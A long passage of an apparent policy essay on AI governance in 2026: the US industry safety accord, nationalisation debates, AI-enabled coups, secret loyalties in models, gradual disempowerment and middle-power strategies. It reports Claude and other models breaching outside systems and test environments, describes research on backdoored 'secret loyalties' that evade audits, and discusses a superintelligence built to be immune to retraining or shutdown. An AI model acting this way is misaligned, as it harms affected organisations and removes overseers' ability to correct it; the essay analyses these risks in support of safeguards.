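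*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that six AI companies agreed to set up. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently. A committee of independent board members will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

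The Accord creates no new legal duties. It says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

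The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some in December at a meeting with the administration, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

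The Accord is fairly strong evidence against a government takeover in the near future, partly because it followed several security incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. These were milder than the disasters Aschenbrenner imagined, but they were the kind of warning he expected to alarm Washington in 2026 or 2027, and the administration responded by asking the companies to supervise themselves.

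It also gives moderate support to Segal's prediction about standards. The companies will meet to agree on safety practices, choose their own auditors and set their own minimum standards, and any later law is likely to start from what they have written. But they made these promises in a meeting with the president and accepted dates when his officials asked for them. They would have had less reason to do either if they had nothing to fear from the government.

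The officials belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists the other members as Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and government personnel chief Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Their job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

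Putting an intelligence chief in charge fits the forecast that security officials will take over AI policy. However, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the group would have. So far, the group has obtained dates for voluntary promises. This is weak evidence for a government project, comparable at most to the 1939 uranium committee, which achieved little for two years. That committee eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but many government committees lead to nothing.

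At the end of 2026, the U.S. government has a voluntary partnership with the AI companies and has made one harsh attempt at control by contract. This is closest to the scenario Pavel and colleagues call "U.S. Companies Lead the Way", in which private firms direct nearly all the research and the government buys what they invent. Stronger signs of a coming government takeover would be compulsory security vetting for researchers, government money for a shared training cluster, or a rule that officials must approve large training runs. The Accord includes none of these. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has until 2028 to come true, and one serious attack could quickly change the government's attitude.

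### One national project or several companies

Security is the best argument for government involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, because doing so would require help from American spy agencies and physical defences around data centres. If he is right, China could steal the winning company's technology and share in the benefits of its lead.

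But a government can protect several companies without merging them. Merging them would also put all the secrets in one place, where a single spy could do the most damage. The Manhattan Project had military guards and strict secrecy, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A single site would also be an easier target for sabotage.

Combining companies' AI work in a joint project could speed up progress or slow it down. If three equal companies pooled their chips, the joint project would have three times as many as each had alone and, in Eth and Davidson's model of the software feedback loop, would improve its software three times as fast. In practice the gain would be smaller, partly because companies already learn from one another.

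A government project would have drawbacks that the model leaves out. Pavel and colleagues point out that governments cannot pay competitive salaries for scarce talent. Taxpayers might also have to replace much of the money that investors and customers now provide. Segal warns that if the government politicises its relationship with the companies or oversteps its role, it would slow innovation and reduce foreign trust in American technology. Control by contract would avoid some of these problems, because the companies would keep paying their staff and selling ordinary products.

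A single project has a safety advantage because no domestic rival is about to overtake it. Aschenbrenner imagines officials who see ambiguous warning signs in a new model and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Competing companies would find that delay very hard to accept. In September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

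Much of this advantage could disappear if hostility between teams rose. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, when skill matters moderately and all capabilities are public, merging five fully hostile teams into two lowers the risk of disaster from 67% to 42%. But if hostility rose from moderate to full at the same time as the merger, the risk would fall only from 45% to 42%. A government project could well raise hostility, since in the RAND scenario it would frighten other governments into starting their own.

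A secret project would also lose some of the outside checks provided by rival companies, independent evaluators and journalists, who now find some of the faults that a developer misses or hides. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government would handle the dangers competently. Even a project with no domestic rivals would need safeguards designed in advance. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and proposes seven safety features.

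Aschenbrenner fears that the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, or that an unvetted employee could misuse it unnoticed. He trusts courts, elections and the military's duty to refuse illegal orders, which have restrained the American government for centuries, more than he trusts company boards. He points out that the country does not keep its nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies rival arsenals. He also wants a government AI project to be more open than the Manhattan Project, which most of Congress and even the vice president did not know about, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the AI project's leading officials.

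In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop in Ottawa where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives considered a future in which one government had the only superintelligence. They identify global tyranny as the main danger if there is a single controllable superintelligence, and an extremely fast, AI-driven war if there are two or more. They recommend checks at every level so that no chief executive, national leader or country can use the technology without restraint. A small group inside a government could abuse a national project as easily as a group inside a company could abuse a private one.

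Nationalisation would remove a check on government that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates. Because a private company objected and could go to court, the public learned that the government would not rule out using Claude for mass surveillance. An official inside a classified project could also object, but might have to break the law to tell anyone outside it. The check is limited, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that accepts its terms, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the army fights. Strict security rules for several separate companies would provide much of the protection against spies that Aschenbrenner wants, while leaving more than one organisation able to refuse the government's terms. The rules would not stop the companies from racing each other, because that would require a law or an agreement among the companies.

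## How power could concentrate inside a country

A company that can refuse a government's terms limits its power, as soldiers, officials and workers long have. Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both, and all of these people can refuse, stall or leave. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take over the government, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down within hours.

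The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied hundreds of campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones, partly because large peaceful movements were better at getting soldiers and officials to change sides.

People can check power by refusing to cooperate, but capable AI could weaken this check by doing their work instead. Analysts predict three ways power could then concentrate. A small group could seize power using AI systems that obey it, a government that gets its income from AI could stop investing in its citizens, or people could gradually lose influence without anyone planning it.

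Governments already use AI heavily. IAPS's *AI Integrity* reports that over 60% of American federal employees use it daily, and according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and help choose targets. Officials who use AI can still refuse an unlawful order, and this check on power disappears only when AI replaces them.

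### Seizing power with obedient AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most sudden of these possibilities in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. An episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), first discusses coups without AI, in which plotters need helpers, any of whom could expose them. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has an independent 2% chance of revealing it. A plot that needs 200 people would stay secret less than 2% of the time, while one that needs 10 would stay secret 82% of the time.

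However, each soldier's decision depends partly on what he expects the others to do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so that they do not have to fight each other. Plotters therefore rush to seize broadcasting stations and announce that they are already in charge. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army stayed in its barracks. Plotters with AI might therefore need only enough force to look like the winners, rather than enough to replace a whole army, and perhaps AI that could persuade everyone else to stay out of it.

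There are several ways to get control of that force. The simplest, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, is a bad chain of command, in which an army trains its AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. Someone might also give the systems a hidden loyalty, or hack many of them at once. A group that alone had the best AI could use it to plan, persuade people and build weapons secretly. Hadshar considers this last route more speculative, and it would probably require a large intelligence explosion.

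For a coup of this kind to work, armed forces must first deploy AI that can use force without a person's consent. One group must control enough of it, and everyone else must lack AI good enough to discover or resist the plot. Fast progress makes these conditions more likely. It widens the capability gap between the leading developer and everyone else, and fear of a foreign rival may push generals to deploy systems before anyone has tested them properly. Slow military purchasing, a weakness in an arms race, would help protect against such a coup.

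Human soldiers each decide whether to obey an order, even if they watch one another. If AI replaced them, thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so whoever shaped the model's training would decide for all of them. A coup would be harder than with any human army if the model reliably refused illegal orders, and much easier if it obeyed one person.

Hadshar points out that mature democracies almost never have coups. This is reassuring about the present, but the record comes entirely from a time when coups needed many people.

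### Loyalties that nobody has disclosed

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. In a narrow version, a set phrase makes the model do one thing, such as approve a login. In a broad version, the model chooses when and how to help that person or group. It might leave a flaw in military software or, if it helps train the next model, pass the loyalty on. As AI does more of the work of AI research, fewer people are in a position to notice.

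Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, report that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that black-box audits, in which testers see only a model's responses, do not detect them. For example, if one prompt in a billion triggers the loyalty, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

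The paper also mentions a widely used frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is weaker evidence, because people noticed it and because slanting answers is far less serious than helping with a coup. Kwon and colleagues also see an advantage for defenders, because a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular. Investigators can list the likely beneficiaries, such as a company's chief executive or a head of state, and check whether the model responds differently to requests that help them than to the same requests made on behalf of strangers.

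### When a government no longer needs taxpayers

A government could also lose interest in its citizens without a coup. *The intelligence curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, bases this argument on countries that live on oil or minerals. Most governments gain from having healthy, educated workers, who produce more and pay more tax. But a government that gets its money from an oilfield needs only enough people to run and guard it. If AI companies came to pay most of the tax, spending on schools and welfare might likewise bring the government no return.

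For power to concentrate this way, AI must replace most paid work instead of making workers more productive. The government must also be able to tax or own the resulting income, and citizens must be unable to force it to share. None of this has happened yet. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied about 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose steeply and AI companies paid most of the increase, it would be an early sign that the argument was right.

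Oil states do not all behave as the argument predicts. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person from 1995 to 2014. Both were very poor around 1970, and each had a single ruler for decades afterwards. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend oil money on the public when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did. This makes the prediction about AI more worrying, because AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that threat along with the need for workers.

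Norway is the standard example of a country that avoided the curse. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for more than sixty years before it found oil in 1969, and its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion. The order of events seems to matter, because strong institutions can control a new source of income but are much harder to build once a small group controls the money. A government that had only a few years between the first large AI profits and the end of most paid work would have to rely on the institutions it already had.

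Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that, on average, oil income did not make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appears after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends on who owns the income, and a government that nationalised its AI industry would be more like an oil state than one that taxed several private companies.

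Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Social Security, the American state pension, accounts for about a fifth of federal spending. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to become pensioners themselves. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour the government does not need. No country has tested whether votes could still protect people if almost nobody's labour were needed, including that of soldiers and police.

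### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody wanted that and every AI system did what its owner asked. People influence the economy, the state and culture through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary to them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people.

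As AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers, firms that insist on human decisions lose customers to firms that use AI. States face similar pressure from foreign rivals, and officials like systems that are quick, consistent and free of ordinary corruption. Each replacement makes sense by itself, but as they accumulate, wages shrink as a share of income, laws become too complicated to follow without AI, and politicians increasingly choose between options that AI has written. Elections continue but have less and less effect on how the country is run.

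Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live very comfortably but no longer steer events, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, energy or land because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Relative disempowerment might be harder to resist, because crime would be falling and incomes rising while it happened.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people notice the problem and use one institution to correct another, they will only move it. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens living on those payments would depend heavily on the state and have no economic power over it. Letting the state restrict harmful AI-made culture would give it more control over what citizens think. Companies that profit from automation can also use their profits to influence both voters and governments.

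The historical argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is weaker than its economic one. The paper draws on Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers granted rights because they needed taxes and soldiers for their wars, and cites Agustina Paglayan's work on public education to show that states invest in the people they depend on. But Paglayan finds that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil conflict in order to teach obedience. This makes schooling better evidence that rulers needed people's compliance than that they needed their skills. The paper's prediction still stands, because AI might give rulers easier ways to secure compliance, but people may have had less bargaining power in the past than the paper assumes.

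Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, such as protest movements, organised opposition and open conflict. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance, which history gives little reason to expect. People also act on what they believe is coming, so fear of AI could cause upheaval before AI itself does, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

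This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss opposition and try to explain why it might fail. But they rely on argument and give no example of a whole society giving up its influence without fighting over it. Jedlička's argument makes a peaceful loss of influence seem less likely, but it doesn't make the outcome seem much safer, because a violent backlash could give a government an excuse to take emergency powers.

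Faster AI progress gives people less time to respond to gradual disempowerment by learning which uses of AI are harmful and changing the law, but it also makes the disempowerment easier to notice. Workers who lose their jobs within three years will probably organise, which they may never do if the losses are spread over thirty.

### Democracy when events move ten times faster

In a 2026 interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50%. Politically, he worries most about one driven by software, because ten years of progress could take place in one year without outsiders understanding what was happening. Residents can see a new data centre and object to it, and politicians respond, but better algorithms are not visible in this way.

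A company might withhold such systems, and governments would also have a legitimate reason to restrict them, because a model that is good at programming is usually good at hacking. Either way, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people would control the technology. By comparison, the public had a decade or two to see Facebook's effects and argue about them, and many people think regulation still came too late.

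Elections would fall behind if events moved ten times faster, as in Forethought's thought experiment, which imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 happening at that speed. The two years between American congressional elections would contain twenty years' worth of events. Voters would be judging a government on problems it had faced, and perhaps made permanent, long before.

Davidson thinks a country could respond either by handing more authority to one trusted leader, which he considers extremely dangerous, or by using AI to speed up democratic institutions. For example, Britain and Germany could each describe their military and political needs to an AI system. The two systems would compare thousands of possible arms agreements and propose one within a day. Elected leaders would then decide whether to accept it.

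The second idea is better, but it depends on AI advisers that leaders have no time to check. Hadshar warns that AI advice could favour the company that built the system, by design or by accident. In her fictional example, which involves no lawbreaking, a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. The government's AI systems forecast economic collapse and Chinese dominance if he does, and he quietly drops the plan. A government could reduce this risk by consulting models from competing developers, though these might all be biased towards the AI industry.

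Davidson also expects governments to replace officials with AI because it will be cheaper and seem more efficient. Human officials can question an order of doubtful legality, such as one for mass surveillance, or carry it out slowly. AI trained to obey completely would do neither, and a president could direct an enormous workforce alone. An elected leader could still argue persuasively for the change, because officials also delay lawful policies that voters have chosen. It would be hard to distinguish a reform that makes the civil service responsive from one that removes the people who could object.

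### Would courts, elections and rivals hold?

Hadshar thinks power could plausibly stay spread out without special measures. AI research may not accelerate enough to give anyone a lasting lead, and competition may keep putting strong models in ordinary people's hands. Politicians, judges, journalists and business owners have power to lose, and will fight newcomers if they can tell what is happening. A would-be dictator might also hesitate to rely on AI that could turn against him.

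Rival companies are probably the strongest of these checks at present. Plotters inside one American company would face other companies with nearly equal AI. That protection would shrink during an intelligence explosion, and merging the companies into one national project would remove it. Rival companies also do little to check a president who can command the armed forces whichever company supplies their AI.

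If the army, the police and the intelligence services used AI models from different developers, one hidden loyalty in a model or one successful hack would not affect all of them. This would cost more than a single system, and officials would have to resist standardising.

Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and they are slow, as the unresolved case between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. They can stop an official who expects to need the law's protection later, but not a group that has already taken control. Elections can't stop such a group either. They work well against a leader who is gradually gaining power and still has to face voters, so their value depends on how early people recognise the danger.

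As of late 2026, these checks look strong enough to withstand AI-assisted acceleration. American institutions openly disagree with one another, several companies compete at the frontier, and people still hold almost all the jobs that a ruler would need to automate. The argument that the checks will fail depends on AI becoming able to replace soldiers and officials faster than institutions can adapt.

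### Safeguards and how they could fail

The most direct protection against an AI-enabled coup is to train AI systems to obey the law above any individual. A military model would then refuse to fire on a parliament, whoever gave the order. But people may disagree about what the law requires, as when two people both claim to be the lawful president after a disputed election. A ruler with a loyal legislature can also change the law before giving the order, and whoever controls a model's weights can retrain it to remove the refusal. The protection therefore depends on the rules about who may alter the model, which should require several people from different institutions to agree to any change.

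Audits could check whether such training worked and whether anyone had tampered with it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of interest* points out that federal agencies have good reason to check AI models for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power, but none to check for loyalty to the president they serve, and that their results are classified. The outside auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House Accord could fill part of this gap. But the companies choose those auditors and depend on the government for contracts and permits, so Congress would need its own evaluators.

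Other proposals aim to keep any one group from having much better AI than everyone else. Hadshar suggests sharing the best models widely when this is safe, and otherwise with trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. She also suggests building data centres in several democracies, publishing what models can do and how companies use them, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. Davidson also favours starting with transparency, because outsiders know too little to write good rules. But wider access gives more people tools for hacking or making weapons, and detailed publication helps foreign rivals catch up.

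Protecting citizens from a slow loss of influence is harder, since there may be no plot to expose. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of large business decisions that AI makes. Governments could also require human decisions in important cases and tax AI income to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because firms will try harder to avoid a limit the more money it costs them, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

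Some safeguards could make matters worse. Stricter government control of AI companies makes it harder for a company executive to seize power but may make it easier for a president. Publicising the danger can lead ambitious people to consider seizing power, or convince them that they must act before someone else does. Hadshar therefore favours measures that a plotter could not easily misuse, such as audits and transparency, over detailed public accounts of how a coup might work.

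She is less sure when to intervene. In *New 80k problem profile*, she considers the argument that one person could hardly end up in charge of everything without seizing power at some point, so the seizure is what to prevent. But the best time to prevent it might be much earlier, when it still looks like an ordinary weakening of checks and balances. For example, a government might replace its inspectors with obedient software, or an army might let one office control all its models. Voters and judges could still reverse such steps at that stage.

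## Countries outside the leading two

Elections, courts and rival companies give Americans some protection against a government with very capable AI, but people elsewhere cannot vote out an American president. Vashistha (2026) writes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested or governed. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and 3 from Europe. By his figures, countries outside the leading two had only about 10% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025.

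A middle power is a state with significant economic or diplomatic influence but no frontier AI developer. In *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper published by the Foundation for American Innovation with the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Ball (2026) expect these countries to gain or lose the most from AI. Unlike the poorest countries, they have working economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform, but they lack the great powers' control over whether and how AI is built.

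### What dependence could cost

A country that relies on foreign models can lose them suddenly. The US government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, and *AI geopolitics*, from the Milan business school SDA Bocconi, treats the episode as a sign that access to models has become a business risk. It is also a diplomatic risk, because a government whose tax office ran on an American model would have to consider that model in every trade dispute with Washington, even without a threat to switch it off.

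Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) expects Latin American countries and other middle powers to gradually lose their freedom of action as they rebuild basic state functions around foreign-owned systems and standards. Leicht and Ball warn that income could move from workers to owners of capital, and from domestic economies to the countries that build AI. Governments would then have less to tax just as more of their citizens needed help.

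Davidson argues in a newsletter post for Forethought that much of the benefit of AI could go to countries outside the United States, provided that they can still buy the best models. AI creates economic value only in combination with other things, such as factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. The makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the gains, and competition between AI companies could push prices down. Davidson thinks that without deliberate action to secure other countries' access to the best models, the United States might end up producing as much as 99% of world output.

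Many governments have responded by seeking "AI sovereignty", but they define it differently. The British politician Tom Tugendhat, in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, says it requires the ability to design, train, run and secure advanced AI systems rather than just use them. Hardly any country outside the leading two could meet this standard. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI will frustrate the broader aim of reducing a country's exposure to others and keeping its freedom of action, and may widen the gap between middle powers and great powers. But they expect the leaders to remain dependent on foreign resources and partners too, which gives other countries some leverage.

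### A model in which AI capability decides almost everything

The bleakest forecast for middle powers comes from *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). Its argument runs as follows:

1. No international agreement stops countries from developing dangerous AI.
2. AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research. After that, the skill of a country's best AI at doing AI research determines how fast all its other important capabilities improve.
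3. The country with the best AI therefore improves fastest, and its lead grows until it has a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The superpowers see this coming and race to build superintelligence first.
5. If a trailing superpower can see that it is about to lose, it has one last chance to attack the leader's AI programme.

The race can end with one superpower permanently dominant, with a war between major powers, or with people losing control of AI and possibly going extinct. War is more likely if AI progress is easy to predict or if the leader fails to hide how advanced its AI is.

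Middle powers have four main strategies in this model, and none of them works reliably:

| Strategy | Why it is unlikely to work |
|---|---|
| Join the race | Middle powers lack the resources |
| Withhold chips or equipment | This delays the superpowers, but they can build their own supply chains in "a handful of years" |
| Threaten nuclear retaliation | The threat is vague and all-or-nothing |
| Ally with a superpower | The ally has to win, and then has to behave well |

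The nuclear threat is weak because AI research advances in small steps. A country with nuclear weapons would have to choose between tolerating one more step and starting a war that might destroy it, and its rivals would expect it to tolerate the step.

The paper calls the last strategy the "Vassal's Wager". For it to succeed, the superpower must reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war and then respect its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could no longer force it to. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were met, the strategy would have about a 41% chance of succeeding.

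That figure makes the alliance look worse than it is. A country that refused to take sides would also risk war and runaway AI, so those risks count against the alliance only if joining increases them. Joining might well do so, for example if the ally supplied chips that sped up the race or hosted data centres that an enemy wanted to destroy.

### Does AI capability outweigh everything else?

The model's central assumption is that access to AI capability matters more than any other factor. The model's third step, in which the leader's advantage can only grow, is the easiest to check against other work. In Eth and Davidson's model of the software feedback loop, the leader's advantage can shrink as well as grow, and a follower can copy or steal the leader's work.

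Even in an intelligence explosion, AI capability could not be the only factor, because a country also needs chips to run its AI researchers. But explosions drove nearly all of the extreme outcomes in RAND's model of economic divergence, which suggests that considering only capability might be a tolerable simplification if there were an explosion. Without one, differences in hardware and in the use of AI decide the result. The simplification is also harder to defend for military power, since Fearon gives good reasons to think that a nuclear-armed country could still deter a rival with much better AI.

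The treatment of supply chains also fits poorly with the assumption of rapid progress. A superpower might need several years to replace Dutch or Taiwanese suppliers, which would be an enormous delay when an intelligence explosion could be over in one or two. The suppliers' power would still be limited, because the leader could keep using the chips it already had and might make a lot of progress on them with better software.

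Governments' beliefs about the assumption could matter as much as whether it is true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that some governments will treat AI as a winner-take-all contest while others see an ordinary technological race. China's leaders do not yet seem to have built their strategy around reaching superintelligence first, so China may not behave as the model predicts. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman recommend in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that policymakers plan for several possible futures. Middle powers have even more reason to do so because they have less influence over which future occurs.

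The single-factor assumption is plausible for the late stages of an intelligence explosion but describes 2026 poorly. During a period of AI-assisted acceleration, a country's factories, suppliers, alliances and weapons would still matter a great deal. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that forecasting becomes harder if AI stops improving before it can automate research. Middle powers would still face dangers in that case, such as losing diplomatic influence if foreign companies automated much of their economies.

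### Using a chokepoint

A few middle powers make things that no AI leader can currently do without. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that Taiwan's TSMC needs to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies produce much of the memory used with those chips. The Netherlands could in theory slow AI everywhere by restricting ASML's sales. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* calls this an appealing "desperation move" for countries that expect to lose from AI, though it might damage the Dutch economy.

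The Netherlands has used this power against China, but under American pressure. Using a chokepoint against a superpower's wishes is harder. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers warned they would run out of parts. Within two months the Dutch government had suspended its order.

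Davidson wants middle powers to supply the United States in return for guaranteed access to its best AI, and to be ready to supply China instead if Washington refuses. He admits this threat is far outside what politicians would consider today. The threat would be especially hard to believe from Taiwan or South Korea, which control some of the strongest chokepoints but depend on the United States for defence.

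He also suggests that allies could later demand "kill switches" that would let them disable American data centres if the United States broke its promise. Such a switch could protect an ally after the United States no longer needed that ally's chips. But a US government that feared Chinese sabotage would be reluctant to give several other countries the means to disable its data centres.

### Building shared computing capacity

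The European Union is trying to reduce its dependence by building more of its own computing capacity. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion. She said Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty would cost €500 billion or more.

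Later that month, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness's *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). By Segal's figures, all the countries outside the leading two combined have less than that. The funding falls well short of the goal, since the seven gigafactories would cost about a twentieth of what four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026 alone.

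European data centres would probably still run on American-designed chips, so they would not make Europe independent. But they could make Europe harder to cut off from AI, because no foreign government can switch off an open-weight model that Europeans have already downloaded and can run on chips they already have. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. A hospital or a tax office can tolerate that lag, but it would be a much more serious handicap for an army during an intelligence explosion. Europe might also have to rely on Chinese developers for the strongest open-weight models.

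*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries develop advanced AI together. Davidson doubts that middle powers could catch up with the United States. Instead of trying, he advises them to host secure data centres for American AI companies in return for guaranteed access to the models. The companies might welcome this because computing capacity abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with their own government.

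### Adopting AI better than the leaders do

Leicht and Ball think the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt AI to their economies and governments. Ding's history of earlier industrial revolutions supports this view. The EU envoy's blueprint takes a similar approach by concentrating on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics, where Europe already has companies and expertise.

Adoption makes sense whether AI progress is fast or slow, but it doesn't solve the problem of access. Davidson argues that AI companies would be less willing to cut off a country that had become a large customer. But the dependence would be lopsided. A medium-sized country might provide 2% of an AI company's revenue while the company's models ran most of that country's hospitals and banks. Such a country would be safer if it could switch between suppliers and controlled some input that the AI companies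 needed. Leicht and Ball likewise want each country to look for an economic bottleneck it could control.

### Allying with a leader

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in giving up independence for access to advanced AI models. It became the first international partner in Stargate, an American programme to build AI data centres, and it invests heavily in the United States. Chatham House, a British think tank, considers it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it used its money, energy and location to obtain that access. Few middle powers have as much spare capital and energy to offer, and the Emirates' access depends on American governments continuing to honour the deal.

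Davidson proposes a fallback to protect allies even after they have lost their bargaining power. Middle powers would ask the United States to build its superintelligence so that it refused to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Americans could still become as rich as they liked. The promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the system, replace it or destroy the computers it ran on. This would permanently hand political and military power to an AI, which Davidson concedes might seem insane to Americans. Checking the promise would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting software.

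Allies could start more modestly by asking now for military AI that obeys international law, and for the right to read the rules that govern its behaviour. This could give them some warning if a government were determined to change those rules, but it would not protect them from that government.

### Joining together to demand limits

Middle powers have more bargaining power as a group. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Taiwan together produce more than a quarter of the world's output and control most of the chokepoints. They could refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to countries that rejected limits on AI, or to buy AI services from them. They could also increase these penalties as the AI research became more dangerous. Leicht points out that regulation alone would give them some influence if enough countries adopted rules that slowed the spread of AI.

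Each member would be tempted to keep trading while relying on the others to stop. The coalition would also have to act early, because a superpower that expected superintelligence within months might accept a year of lost trade, and by then its own supply chains might be less exposed. Davidson adds that countries that start taking superintelligence seriously might try to speed up its development instead of limiting it.

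### Could debt and overreach undo the leaders?

All these strategies assume that the United States and China will stay ahead. But in an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen, and Eric Schmidt, who helped propose MAIM, argue that the two countries may be unable to afford the AI empires they are building.

The essay calls AI an imperial technology because advanced models need scarce chips, energy, minerals and capital, and a few American and Chinese companies control the results. Everyone else depends on models they cannot inspect and on services that the owners could reprice or withdraw overnight. Poorer countries supply minerals and cheap labour for sorting training data, then buy back the finished product. The essay compares this with the nineteenth-century British Empire, which drew much of its power from coaling stations,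 telegraph cables, sea routes and the City of London's finances.

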